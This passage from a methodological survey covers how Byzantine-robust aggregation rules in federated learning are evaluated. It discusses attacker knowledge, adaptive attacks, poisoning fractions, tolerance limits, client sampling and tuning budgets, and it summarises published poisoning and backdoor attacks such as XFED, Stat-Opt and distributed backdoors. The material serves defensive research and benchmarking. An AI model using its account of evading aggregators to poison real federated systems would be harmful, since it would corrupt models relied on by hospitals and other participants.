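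In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) argue that the assumption is a worst case but still realistic, because an attacker might eavesdrop on the connections between clients and server. The attacker would also have to get past any encryption on those connections, so calling the assumption realistic is hard to justify for most deployments.

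In the defence that Fang and colleagues propose, the server adds several copies of one client's update before it aggregates. It chooses that client by applying a fixed formula to the updates it receives. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't access the copies because the server is secure, but an attacker who knows the formula and sees every update could work out which one was copied without breaking into the server. The attacker would lack at most the number of copies.

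Shejwalkar and Houmansadr give a better reason for assuming an attacker who knows everything. They concede that such an attacker has limited practical significance, but use one to find out how bad an attack could get. An aggregator that withstands this attacker should also withstand one who knows less. A failure is harder to interpret, because the attack might depend on information that no real attacker would have.

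The CIFAR-10 attacks above worked without this information, which suggests that the attacker often doesn't need it. The earlier example with ten malicious clients out of 50 helps explain why. If honest data are IID, the average of the ten clients' own honest updates differs from the true mean by about 0.32σ in each coordinate. That error is larger than the intended shift of 0.25σ, but the resulting malicious update is still less than half as far from the centre as a typical honest one. With non-IID data the estimate could be much worse, so benchmarks should run attacks both with and without this information and report the results separately.

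Mouri and colleagues object to the assumption that attackers can coordinate. To agree on their updates in every round, malicious clients need something like a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under central command. Firewalls may detect the traffic, phones join and leave unpredictably, and losing the command server ends the attack. They add that hospitals and banks monitor their systems closely enough to make coordination easy to detect. This last claim seems too strong, because two compromised hospitals might need to exchange only one message per round.

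In XFED, each malicious client trains on its own data and then shifts the result along a direction fixed in advance. It sets the size of the shift using only the shared models the server has sent it. Mouri and colleagues report that the attack got past eight defences and outperformed six earlier attacks across six datasets. However, a server with a small trusted dataset could reduce the damage.

XFED calls this "non-collusive", meaning that clients share no information while generating the update. The definition allows them to agree beforehand. In the paper's example, the same malware infects every device and gives them all the same goal. If it also gives them the same direction for their updates, the malicious updates will line up, and the aggregator will still face clients that act together. XFED shows that an attacker may not need communication between clients, but coordinated attacks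 remain just as relevant as a test.

### Does a robustness claim need an adaptive attack?

An adaptive attack is one designed against the specific aggregator under test. The case for requiring one has four premises:

1. To call an aggregator robust is to make a claim about attackers who want it to fail, and not only about the attacks in one paper.
2. Such attackers will change their methods when the current ones don't work.
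3. They can often find out which aggregator the server uses, or do nearly as well without knowing.
4. A fixed suite mostly contains attacks that researchers designed with other aggregators in mind, so a new aggregator can pass simply because nobody has tried to break it.

If all four hold, passing a fixed suite is weak evidence of robustness, and someone has to attack the new aggregator on purpose.

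An author can avoid the first premise by making a narrower claim, such as that an aggregator tolerates mislabelled data. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) adopts the second premise, which is hard to dispute for a deliberate attacker, though a broken sensor won't adapt. Min-Max and Min-Sum give the third premise some support, since they did almost as well as the tailored attack. Fang and colleagues also note that a server may publish its aggregation protocol.

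The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and there is good evidence for it. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, Stat-Opt has no noticeable effect when the attacker doesn't know the aggregator, so a version built for Krum is a weak test of a new rule. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, a defence that gives each client a suspicion score and removes those that look malicious, against an attack designed for it. In many settings, FLDetector missed most of the malicious clients.

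Authors can also test their own aggregators this way. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed an aggregator called divide-and-conquer, which finds the direction in which updates vary most and removes those furthest along it. They then designed an attack against it, which did more damage to it on three IID datasets than any other attack they tried. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, divide-and-conquer's largest loss of accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 36.8% for earlier robust aggregators. The 6.1% would be less convincing if they had adapted their attacks only to the older aggregators.

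### Tailored attacks and equal terms

The main objection to adaptive attacks is that they make aggregators hard to compare, because the scores also depend on the quality of each attack. If a researcher spends a month on an attack against aggregator A and an afternoon on one against B, B will probably look better. Stat-Opt's attack on Krum, for example, was tailored to it but not very effective, if Shejwalkar and Houmansadr are right. Researchers who attack their own aggregator also have a reason to stop before they find a strong attack.

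An attack that gives the attacker more knowledge or more clients than a defence was built for does not refute the defence's original claim. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of A Little Is Enough asked for a clearer threat model because some of the methods attacked in the paper might still be robust in their original setting.

This objection shows that tailored attacks can't replace a common suite, but not that a common suite is enough. Running the same attacks on every aggregator allows a controlled comparison, while an attack designed for one aggregator tests whether that aggregator's score depends on not having been targeted. A good benchmark should therefore include a common suite and one tailored attack per aggregator, and report the two sets of results separately. The tailored attacks should be designed with equal effort and assume the same attacker knowledge.

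González and colleagues offer a practical way to put equal effort into attacking each aggregator. Their library includes versions of A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation with adjustable strength. For each aggregator, the software searches the same predefined range of strengths and keeps the one that pushes the output furthest from the honest average, so the resulting attack may differ between aggregators.

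The ten numbers from the first section, where the honest clients' average is 1, illustrate the effect. The two malicious clients send the same number, which takes every value from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.05.

| Aggregator | Output when both send 10 | Most damaging value | Output at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.80 | 10 | 2.80 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.05 | 1.10 or more | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.30 or more | 1.08 |
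| Krum, f = 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 to 1.40 | 1.20 |

When both attackers send 10, Krum performs best of the four rules. When the attackers instead search equally hard for damaging values against each rule, Krum performs worst of the three robust rules and the median performs best. The mean's result depends on where the search stops, since a larger number would always do more damage.

Such a search finds only the best attack of one kind. In González and colleagues' example, the trimmed mean performs well under the tuned version of A Little Is Enough but worse under two other attacks. The search also maximises the error in a single round, whereas an attacker wants to damage the final model. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that the effects of attacks coordinated only within rounds partly cancel out across rounds, so choosing the most damaging update in each round may not produce the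 most damaging attack overall.

A search over attack strengths may also miss the weak point of a defence like FLDetector, which removes clients instead of only combining their updates. Attacking it properly may take human ingenuity, which can't be measured exactly. Researchers can still spend the same number of working hours and trial runs attacking each aggregator, have someone other than its designer build the attack, and publish the attempts that failed. Without such a record, readers can't tell how seriously anyone tried to break the aggregator.

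## What the poisoning fraction measures and how it is varied

Attack results usually come with a figure such as "20% malicious", which can mean at least four things. It may be the share of all clients that are malicious, the share of clients in a particular round that are malicious, the share of its examples that a malicious client alters, or the share of the training data that malicious clients hold. These can differ widely within one experiment, and an aggregator that withstands 20% in one sense may fail at 20% in another.

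### One federation, four fractions

Suppose four hospitals hold 10,000 patient records between them. Hospital A has 6,000, B has 2,000, and C and D have 1,000 each. Hospital A is malicious and changes the labels on half of its records.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Malicious clients among all clients | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Malicious clients in a round | 25% if all four take part; 0% or 50% if the server draws two |
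| Altered examples inside the malicious client | 3,000 of 6,000, or 50% |
| Data weight held by malicious clients | 6,000 of 10,000, or 60% |

Multiplying the last two gives the share of all labels that are false, which is 30% here. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's label-flip budget is this kind of fraction.

Which fraction matters depends partly on whether the aggregator weights clients by how much data they hold. Suppose A stops relabelling and instead reverses its update, sending −1 while the three honest hospitals send 1. The unweighted mean is 0.5, so the model still improves, though slowly. The weighted mean is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model gets worse.

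A weighted median fails completely here. It returns the value with half of the total weight on either side, so hospital A, with 60% of the weight, sets the output to whatever it sends. The weighted geometric median fails in the same way. An ordinary median counts each hospital once, so if the honest hospitals sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, it would return 0.95 even if A sent minus one million.

Describing this federation as 25% malicious, well under half, would be accurate but would mislead anyone running a weighted median, because that median's limit depends on share of weight rather than number of hospitals. A similarly lopsided federation appears in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), which used a set of skin images in which one of six centres holds 53.4% of the training data. Dropping the weights restores the limit by count, but it also wastes much of the largest hospital's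 data when that hospital is honest. If the weights are kept and the server trusts the record counts that hospitals report, A can gain weight by exaggerating its count.

### Tolerance limits by count

An aggregator's tolerance limit is the largest number of malicious clients for which its guarantee holds. If f of the n clients are malicious, the coordinate-wise median requires f to be less than n/2. The trimmed mean has the same limit, because it must drop at least f values from each end and still have some left to average. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2.

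| Clients | Limit for median and trimmed mean | Limit for Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 |
| 100 | 49 | 48 |

The same fraction can therefore be a hard test in one federation and an easy one in another. With five clients, one malicious client is already Krum's limit, while 20 malicious clients out of 100 is less than half its limit. With four clients, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same rule as the median, since both average the middle two values, so listing both in a table doesn't compare different rules.

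Krum has no guarantee with four clients and one attacker, but its formula still gives an output, so a careless experimenter could include this case. Each update's score would count only one neighbour (4 − 1 − 2 = 1). If the attacker, A, can see honest hospital D's update and sends an exact copy, both score zero and Krum returns D's update. A can therefore choose which honest hospital the model follows in every round, although it can't push the model wherever it likes.

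### How non-IID data lower the limit

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of malicious clients that can make the error arbitrarily large. A single malicious client can do this to the plain mean. No aggregator can have a breakdown point above one half, because when half the clients are malicious, the server has no way to distinguish them from the honest half.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that differences between honest clients can push this ceiling well below one half. They describe the differences with two numbers, G and B. At every point in training, the squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, averaged over the honest clients, must be at most

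G² + B² · (squared length of the average gradient).

G allows a fixed amount of disagreement between clients' gradients, and B allows disagreement that grows with the average gradient. Most earlier theory set B to zero, which rules out even some simple problems. In one example, two clients fit a single parameter θ, and one has gradient θ while the other always has gradient 0. Each client's squared distance from the average gradient is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows, so no fixed G can bound it.

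Their theorem says that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The ceiling is 50% when B² = 0, 33% when B² = 1, 25% when B² = 2 and 10% when B² = 8. In the earlier example of three honest clients with one class each, the average update has a squared length of 1/3, and each update lies a squared distance of 2/3 from it. If the second value stayed twice the first throughout training and G were negligible, B² would be 2 and the ceiling 25%. For ten clients with one class each, the same calculation gives B² = 9 and a ceiling of about 9%.

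The proof uses a case in which the server can't tell which clients are malicious. Suppose there are ten hospitals, three of them malicious. Three hospitals have data that strongly favour one model, three have data that strongly favour another, and the remaining four favour the second model so weakly that their error is almost the same with either. If the three that strongly favour the second model are malicious, the best model for the seven honest hospitals is close to the first. If the three that favour the first are malicious, the best model is the second. The server receives the same information in both cases, so any answer it gives is badly wrong in one of them. Three malicious hospitals are enough because four of the seven honest ones have almost no effect on which model is best, which leaves three honest hospitals against three malicious ones. The case requires B² to be at least 4/3,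 the value at which the ceiling is 30%.

Below the breakdown point, malicious clients still cause some error that no algorithm can avoid. Allouah and colleagues show that it can be as large as

(G²/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With 20 clients and B² = 2, the second factor is 1/16 for one attacker, 1/6 for two, 3/8 for three and 1 for four, and at five the bound becomes infinite. Going from 5% to 20% malicious thus multiplies the unavoidable error by 16. With B = 0 it would multiply it by six.

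These are worst cases for losses with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, and people running a benchmark will rarely know B for their data. But Allouah and colleagues also observed breakdown points much lower than one half in experiments. The limits in the table above are therefore best read as upper bounds, and a result at 20% poisoning on an IID split is weak evidence of how an aggregator will perform at 20% on an uneven one.

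### The number of attackers the server expects

To run Krum or the trimmed mean, a server has to assume a number of attackers. In experiments this is often the true number, which a server would not know outside an experiment. Khan and colleagues, for instance, define the trimmed mean as dropping as many values from each end as there are compromised clients.

The table shows how a trimmed mean of ten updates changes when the assumed number of malicious clients is wrong. The middle column uses the earlier example, in which eight honest clients send numbers from 0.7 to 1.3 and two malicious ones send 10. In the right-hand column, every client is honest, but two treat a rare disease and send 5, while the other eight send 0. The honest average is 1 in both cases.

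| Assumed attacker count | Two attackers send 10 | No attackers, two unusual clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one leaves one malicious value in the average, which can shift the result by any amount. If the attackers sent 1,000 instead of 10, the output at an assumed count of 1 would be about 126. Overestimating does almost no harm in the middle column, since the honest clients there nearly agree. In the right-hand column, where nobody attacked, overestimating removes everything the model could have learned about the rare disease.

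Krum is much less sensitive than the trimmed mean to an underestimated count. On the numbers in the middle column, it returns 1.3 with an assumed count of 0 and 1.0 with any count from 1 to 3. A comparison that gives every rule the true count can't show this difference. It also can't show how much trimming worsens results without an attack if the researchers switch trimming off for the clean run, as Li and colleagues probably did.

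### Random and fixed participation

The share of malicious clients in a round equals their overall share if every client takes part, but varies from round to round if the server samples clients. Chen and colleagues argue that many attack papers ignore this variation and place a fixed number of malicious clients in each round, which gives the attacker far more influence than random sampling would.

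They illustrate the gap with 100 clients, of which the server draws ten per round. How many must an attacker control for at least four of the ten to be malicious with 99% probability? Chen and colleagues answer 71. That is correct if the server can draw the same client twice in one round, since 71 malicious clients then give a probability of 99.1% and 70 give 98.9%. A server would normally draw ten different clients. If M of the 100 are malicious, the probability of drawing exactly k of them is then

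C(M, k) · C(100 − M, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up for k from 4 to 10 gives 98.88% for M = 68 and 99.09% for M = 69, so 69 clients are enough. The argument survives the correction, because an attacker would still need more than two thirds of all clients to be nearly certain of 40% of a round.

Few attackers need that certainty, however. The same formula shows what happens when 20 of the 100 clients are malicious:

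| Malicious clients among the ten drawn | Share of rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 31.8% |
| 3 | 20.9% |
| 4 | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 2.5% |

A server that assumes two attackers per round, the average, underestimates the number in almost a third of rounds. In 2.5% of rounds, at least half of the updates are malicious, which is more than a median can tolerate. The chance of at least one such round in 100 is about 92%. Malicious clients that communicate would know when they had reached half and could save their strongest attack for that round. An experiment with exactly two malicious clients in every round doesn't test what happens when there are more. So fixed participation doesn't always overstate the attacker's strength, though Chen and colleagues are right that it usually does.

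They also put the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, which is the chance that the server draws one particular client in five particular rounds. If an attacker controls ten of the 100 clients, the server draws at least one of them in a given round 67% of the time, and in all five rounds about 13% of the time.

The malicious share of all clients can differ greatly from the malicious share of updates in a round. Four malicious clients out of 100 are 4% of clients, but if the experimenter forces all four into each round of ten, they supply 40% of the updates. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, ran backdoor attacks with four malicious clients under both random sampling and forced participation. They kept total exposure equal by using 200 rounds with random sampling and 20 with forced participation, which both produce 80 malicious updates on average. Many papers leave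 out the details needed for such a check. Lian and colleagues found that, in a sample of fifteen papers that use a particular multi-client backdoor as a baseline, four don't report how many clients carry out the attack and eight don't say whether those clients are forced into rounds or sampled.

### More attackers or a better attack

An attack can also look better designed than it is when the number of attackers is not controlled. The baseline in those fifteen papers is the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which splits a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, into pieces and has each malicious client train on one piece. Its inventors reported that this works better than having one client train on the whole trigger. But the split attack used four clients and the whole-trigger attack used one, so the comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues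 coded nineteen studies of such attacks and found none that compared split and whole triggers with the same attackers.

A comparison missing from earlier work separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. Adding attackers without splitting the trigger raised the attack's success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions had been tuned equally. Whether splitting helped the attack depended largely on where the pieces were placed in the image.

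Their version of DBA's original test suggests that even the number of attackers is a stand-in for the number of malicious updates, which seems to explain most of DBA's advantage. One hundred honest rounds after the last malicious update, the attack success rate was 8.5 points higher with the split trigger than with a single attacker who had sent one malicious update. With four attackers using the whole trigger, it was 22.8 points higher than with that single attacker. One attacker who sent four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of those four attackers.

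Lian and colleagues therefore propose reporting an attacker's budget, which includes the number of malicious clients, the updates they submit, the poisoned examples behind those updates and the total aggregation weight. Their experiments cover only backdoors with pixel triggers in image classification, but the problem applies to any comparison of attacks. If one paper tests attack X with 20% malicious clients and another tests attack Y with 10%, Y is not necessarily the weaker attack, even if an aggregator withstands only Y.

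### Crossing clients with altered labels

The amount of data poisoning depends on the share of clients that are malicious and the share of examples that each one alters. In *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) varied both from 10% to 100% on MNIST, in steps of 10 percentage points. They tested all 100 combinations on seven kinds of model, with 10 clients and with 100.

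Different combinations of how many clients flip labels and how many labels each one flips can produce the same share of false labels. If 40% of clients each flip 20% of their labels, 8% of all labels are false, and the same is true if 20% of clients each flip 40%. For logistic regression, a few clients that flipped many labels did more damage than many clients that flipped a few. The opposite was true for a simple neural network, and there was almost no difference for a support vector classifier.

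With plain averaging, equal IID datasets and a single full-data gradient per client, the mean of the clients' gradients is the gradient on all their data combined, so the two cases should be identical on average. Any differences beyond chance must then come from the longer training that clients do between rounds. The comparisons call for some caution because Bhatnagar and colleagues drew each model's comparison from either the 10-client or the 100-client grid, whichever looked smoother.

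The grid included no robust aggregators, for which the share of malicious clients and the share of labels each one flips have quite different effects. If 60% of clients flip 10% of their labels, malicious clients are in the majority and exceed every tolerance limit based on their number, yet only 6% of all labels are false and the malicious updates are close to honest ones. If 10% of clients flip 60% of their labels, the total is still 6%, but the share of malicious clients is well below the median's limit. Beyond a tolerance limit, an attacker could do unbounded harm, but a mild label flip may do very little.

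Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, ran a smaller grid of twelve scenarios and did include robust aggregators. Five organisations trained a model to tell four types of Raspberry Pi computer apart by how fast they run a piece of code. One, two or three malicious organisations each flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their labels.

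Under plain averaging, accuracy stayed above 0.9 when malicious organisations flipped up to half of their labels, but collapsed when they flipped 75% or more. This is probably because they replaced each flipped label with one of the three wrong types at random, so the true type remained the most common label, even in a malicious organisation's data, until 75% of labels were flipped.

The number of malicious organisations and the share of labels each one flips affected accuracy differently here. Two organisations that each flip half of their labels poison the same 20% of all labels as one that flips all of its own, if the organisations count equally. Plain averaging kept its accuracy above 0.9 in the first case, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with a single heavily poisoned organisation. The median held at about 0.9 with one malicious organisation. It also did better than Zeno, an aggregator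 that ranks clients by how much their updates seem to reduce the model's error, when malicious organisations flipped no more than half of their labels. Above half, Zeno was as good or better, so a study that tested only one level could have recommended either rule, depending on the level.

Krum scored 0.6896 in all twelve scenarios, even with three of the five organisations malicious, when its limit is one. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Krum always picked the update from organisation 3, and Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues only poisoned organisations 1, 2 and 4. The resulting model recognised only two of the four device types. Poisoning organisation 3 would have been a much more informative test, since with non-IID data, which clients are malicious can matter as much as how many there are.

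### Is 20% a realistic threat?

Researchers disagree about how large the poisoning fraction should be. Chen and colleagues consider the common range of 20% to 50% unrealistic because breaking into that many devices is expensive, and they propose 1% to 10% instead. According to Khan and colleagues, *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) makes a similar argument based on the operational and financial cost of controlling so many devices, and finds that attacks weaken when only a small percentage of clients is malicious.

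Khan and colleagues' own evidence comes from the large language task described in the first section, which uses data from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site whose users serve as the clients. The Stat-Opt attack did significant damage to plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, which would mean 60,000 hijacked devices, but it did none when the percentage was low. Khan and colleagues give the harmless range as below 5% in one sentence and below 2% in another. Both can be true, but 2% is the safer figure to quote. That is about 6,000 devices, or an average of one malicious client among the 50 that the server draws each round.

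This is good evidence that one untargeted attack fails on one task, but weaker evidence that low fractions are safe. Khan and colleagues report that *Back to the Drawing Board* found some effect on plain averaging on three other datasets, even when only 0.01% of clients were malicious. Backdoors may also need fewer malicious clients than untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under conditions they considered realistic, and several still succeeded on image and text data.

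The argument from cost also has gaps. It assumes that an attacker must break into existing devices, but Lian and colleagues mention Sybil identities, which are fake clients registered by one attacker. If the server doesn't check who is joining, a thousand of these may cost little more than ten. The argument also concerns large networks of phones and sensors, the setting Chen and colleagues study. In a federation of n clients, the smallest possible poisoning fraction is 1/n. One compromised hospital out of four is 25%, and a range of 1% to 10% excludes any attack on a federation with fewer than ten members.

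High fractions also help distinguish aggregators from one another. When the fraction is too low to harm plain averaging, robust rules can differ only in how much they reduce accuracy. This helps an operator of a phone network decide whether to use a robust rule at all, but it doesn't show which rule would hold up best under a heavier attack. Khan and colleagues, despite their doubts about realism, use 20% as their default to stay comparable with earlier work. Both kinds of test seem necessary, but it is a mistake to present a result at 40% as an estimate of everyday risk, or a result at 1% as proof of robustness.

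### Sweeping past the limit

The dispute matters less if a study reports results for a range of poisoning fractions instead of one. With 20 clients, a study could reasonably test 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 malicious clients. The run with zero measures how much accuracy the aggregator loses when there is no attack, one or two cover the more realistic threats, and 8 and 9 are the limits for Krum and the median. If data is split unevenly between clients, an aggregator may fail well before its limit, so the study might also need to test 5. Interpolating between tested values is risky because Chen and colleagues found that, under random sampling, adding attackers often didn't make a backdoor more successful.

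Poisoning fractions beyond the aggregator's limit help check whether the attack is strong enough. With 12 of 20 clients malicious, the median cannot protect the model against a competent attacker. If accuracy is still close to that of the clean run, the attack is probably too weak, and its results at lower fractions are also weak evidence that the median is robust.

One version of the sweep should set the assumed attacker count to the true number, and another should fix it, say at four, as a server operator would have to. Each point needs several runs with different clients as attackers. For every run, the paper should report the data weight the malicious clients hold and, if the server samples clients, how many malicious updates it received in each round. Turning an honest client malicious also removes its data from training, so some of the drop along the curve would have happened if that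 client had left. A run without the client measures how much.

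## Keeping data, training and tuning equal across aggregators

The three results below are all for the trimmed mean on MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious and the Stat-Opt attack, so they look as though they should agree.

| Source | Training | No attack | Under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | FedAvg, 50 rounds | 98% | 96% | 2 |
| Khan and colleagues | FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | 92% | 80% | 12 |
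| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 rounds | 94% | 73% | 21 |

A new aggregator that lost 10 points on this test would look much worse than the trimmed mean in the first row and much better than the trimmed mean in the third. Researchers therefore have to run competing aggregators themselves instead of copying scores from other papers. Even then, the conditions they choose can decide which aggregator scores best.

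### What 50 papers chose

Khan and colleagues counted how often the 50 defence papers in their review made certain choices:

| Choice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| MNIST as the only dataset | about 30% |
| IID client data | about 50% |
| FedSGD as the training algorithm | about 40% |
| Simple attacks, such as label or sign flips | about 40% |
| A cross-device setting | 24% |
| Results for individual clients | 4% |

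The counts measure how common each choice is, but not how often it changed a paper's conclusion. Khan and colleagues reran the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover under different conditions to find out how much the choices can matter. FedRecover is a defence that uses updates stored on the server to try to repair a poisoned model after training.

### Datasets and models

With FedAvg and 20% of clients malicious, Stat-Opt lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST and about 50 points on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues also give the MNIST loss as 2 points, as in the table above, but the contrast with CIFAR-10 is still clear. Someone testing only on MNIST could have attributed the small loss to the trimmed mean's robustness rather than to the dataset.

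The other two defences also did better on easy data. FLDetector detected every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even with slight noise in the images or labels. It detected none on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes where each client holds one real writer's samples. FedRecover raised a poisoned MNIST model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below its pre-attack accuracy, but remained 11 points below on FEMNIST and 19 below on CIFAR-10.

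A harder dataset doesn't always make a better test. Li and colleagues ran the A Little Is Enough attack with FedSGD on IID data. On MNIST, the plain mean scored 96.98% and the trimmed mean 96.27%, while on CIFAR-10 both scored 10%. The attack failed against both rules on MNIST and defeated both on CIFAR-10, so neither result helps in choosing between them. A useful test needs a dataset and an attack that defeat the plain mean but not every robust aggregator.

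Researchers often change the model along with the dataset, so it is hard to tell which one affected the results. Li and colleagues trained a simple two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference in the attack's effect between the two setups to the spread of honest updates, which depends on both the model and the dataset.

### How the data are split

Under Stat-Opt, the trimmed mean's score on Fashion-MNIST fell 9 points, from 84% on the mildest FCJ split to 75% on the most uneven one. With Dirichlet splits, it fell 21 points, from 80% to 59%. Without an attack, the added skew lowered the score by only 5 points with FCJ and 2 with Dirichlet, so a clean run would not have shown that the Dirichlet split was the more harmful one under attack.

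Khan and colleagues attribute this to how the honest updates are distributed. Under FCJ, each honest update is close to others from the same group, and clients have nearly equal amounts of data. Under a Dirichlet split, as in FEMNIST, the amount of data and the number of classes vary widely between clients, and a malicious update can be harder to detect among the scattered honest ones. However, the strongest settings tested, a bias of 0.9 for FCJ and α = 0.1 for Dirichlet, are on different scales, so the test doesn't show that Dirichlet splits are harder at an equal amount of skew.

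Experiments that use the same method to split data among clients can still use different settings. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found papers that used Dirichlet splits with α = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Even at the same α, two random draws can produce quite different splits when there are few clients. Researchers should therefore save the assignment of examples to clients, use it for every aggregator, and repeat the whole comparison on several assignments.

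### Training algorithm and number of rounds

In the first section's comparison on MNIST, poisoning lowered accuracy by 2 points with FedAvg and by 15 in an earlier FedSGD study. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to FedAvg's faster convergence. However, their run lasted 50 rounds, a fortieth of the earlier study's length, and they had chosen its settings carefully, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the algorithm. The contrast is good evidence that a fast, well-tuned set-up is harder to poison, but weaker evidence that FedAvg itself is more robust.

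Li and colleagues show that the better algorithm depends on the data and the attack. Under A Little Is Enough on IID CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean scored 10% with FedSGD and 77.66% with FedAvg. On non-IID data without an attack, FedSGD was ahead, at 80.98% against 62.98%. The algorithm can also change the order of the aggregators. These are their accuracies on IID CIFAR-10 under sign-flip, in per cent:

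| Aggregator | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 68.76 | 73.86 |
| Trimmed mean | 68.49 | 66.52 |
| Geometric median | 65.29 | 10.00 |
| Krum | 65.24 | 70.41 |

The trimmed mean beats Krum by 3 points with FedSGD but loses to it by 4 with FedAvg. The geometric median ties with Krum under one of these algorithms and fails completely under the other. Some of the difference between the algorithms probably comes from the attack, because malicious clients reversed every local step and FedAvg had 50 local steps per round.

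FedSGD and FedAvg can't be given both equal rounds and equal gradient steps, because FedAvg clients take several steps per round. Li and colleagues ran FedSGD for 6,000 rounds and FedAvg for 600, so each client took 6,000 gradient steps under FedSGD and 30,000 under FedAvg. Matching the rounds would have widened the gap in steps, and matching the steps would have widened the gap in communication. It is safer to compare aggregators within each algorithm and report both sets of results.

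FedSGD can make a new defence look more useful than it is, even though it gives the attacker more time. FedRecover had 15 points to recover in the slow MNIST set-up and only 2 in the fast one. Khan and colleagues also compared FedRecover with discarding the poisoned model and retraining from scratch with only honest clients. In one test with equal communication, retraining reached about 80% and FedRecover about 76%.

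The starting point also matters, because some experiments attack from the first round and others attack an already trained model. Dao and colleagues start from a model trained with the plain mean. On CIFAR-10, they then train it for 300 rounds under each defence before the attack begins, to give it time to adjust.

### Learning rate and momentum

Aggregators return updates of different lengths, so running them all at the same learning rate can make the comparison unfair. Suppose all clients are honest and send the same update of length 10, and norm clipping shrinks it to length 2. At the same rate, the model moves a fifth as far as it would under the plain mean. Multiplying the clipped aggregator's rate by five would remove the difference.

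Krum may need smaller steps than averaging because its output is noisier. If the updates of 20 honest clients vary independently with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the noise in their mean is about 0.22σ, while the noise in the single update Krum returns is close to σ. Li and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their aggregators, starting at 0.1 and halving the rate twice. This kept the conditions identical, but some aggregators might have done better at another rate.

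Dao and colleagues' results may contain this kind of effect. They set the server's learning rate to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 58% of triggered images under the plain mean and 83% under the trimmed mean. After the attack stopped, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under the mean but only 20 under the trimmed mean.

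Dao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a separate test with the plain mean, where a low server learning rate made a backdoor slower to take hold and slower to fade. If the trimmed mean ran without a server rate, and so took full steps, part of the difference between the two rules may come from the learning rate. Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, well above the one they used for the defences.

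Momentum can matter just as much. A client that uses it sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. At the common value of 0.9, each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the new gradient. If the noise is independent from step to step and the true gradient changes slowly, this cuts the standard deviation of the noise to √(0.1/1.9), or about 23%, of its original value. A Little Is Enough shifts its updates by a multiple of that standard deviation, so the same multiple produces a shift less than a quarter as large. If one aggregator's clients use momentum and another's don't, the difference in results could easily be due to momentum rather than the aggregators.

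### Equal search budgets

Since identical settings can favour one aggregator, researchers should put equal effort into tuning each one. They might run 25 trials per aggregator, using the same search procedure and the same criterion for choosing the best settings. For the median, which has no setting of its own, they could use all 25 to tune the learning rate and momentum, while for norm clipping they would also have to tune the threshold. They could instead allow each aggregator equal computing time, which would mean fewer trials for a rule such as Krum, which compares every pair of updates. Either budget is defensible if the paper reports it.

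Unequal tuning budgets create false differences between aggregators even when tuning has no real effect. Suppose every setting of two aggregators is equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 trials will average 1.9 points above the true level, while a single trial will average the true level. Trying 20 settings for a new aggregator and one for each rival would therefore show a lead of about two points for a rule that is no better. Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds removes this kind of luck, but not the real benefit of a longer search.

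Published settings may not reproduce published results. Khan and colleagues reran FedRecover on Fashion-MNIST and couldn't reach the original paper's accuracy at its stated learning rate of 0.0003, so they used 0.003 instead.

Researchers also need data for judging the trials. Khan and colleagues set aside some of each client's examples, pooled them and tuned on the pool. This is much better than tuning on the test set, but it assumes that someone can collect clean examples from the clients, which a server in federated learning normally can't do. An aggregator tuned this way has benefited from clean data, even if its formula never uses any.

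### Tuning for one attack at a time

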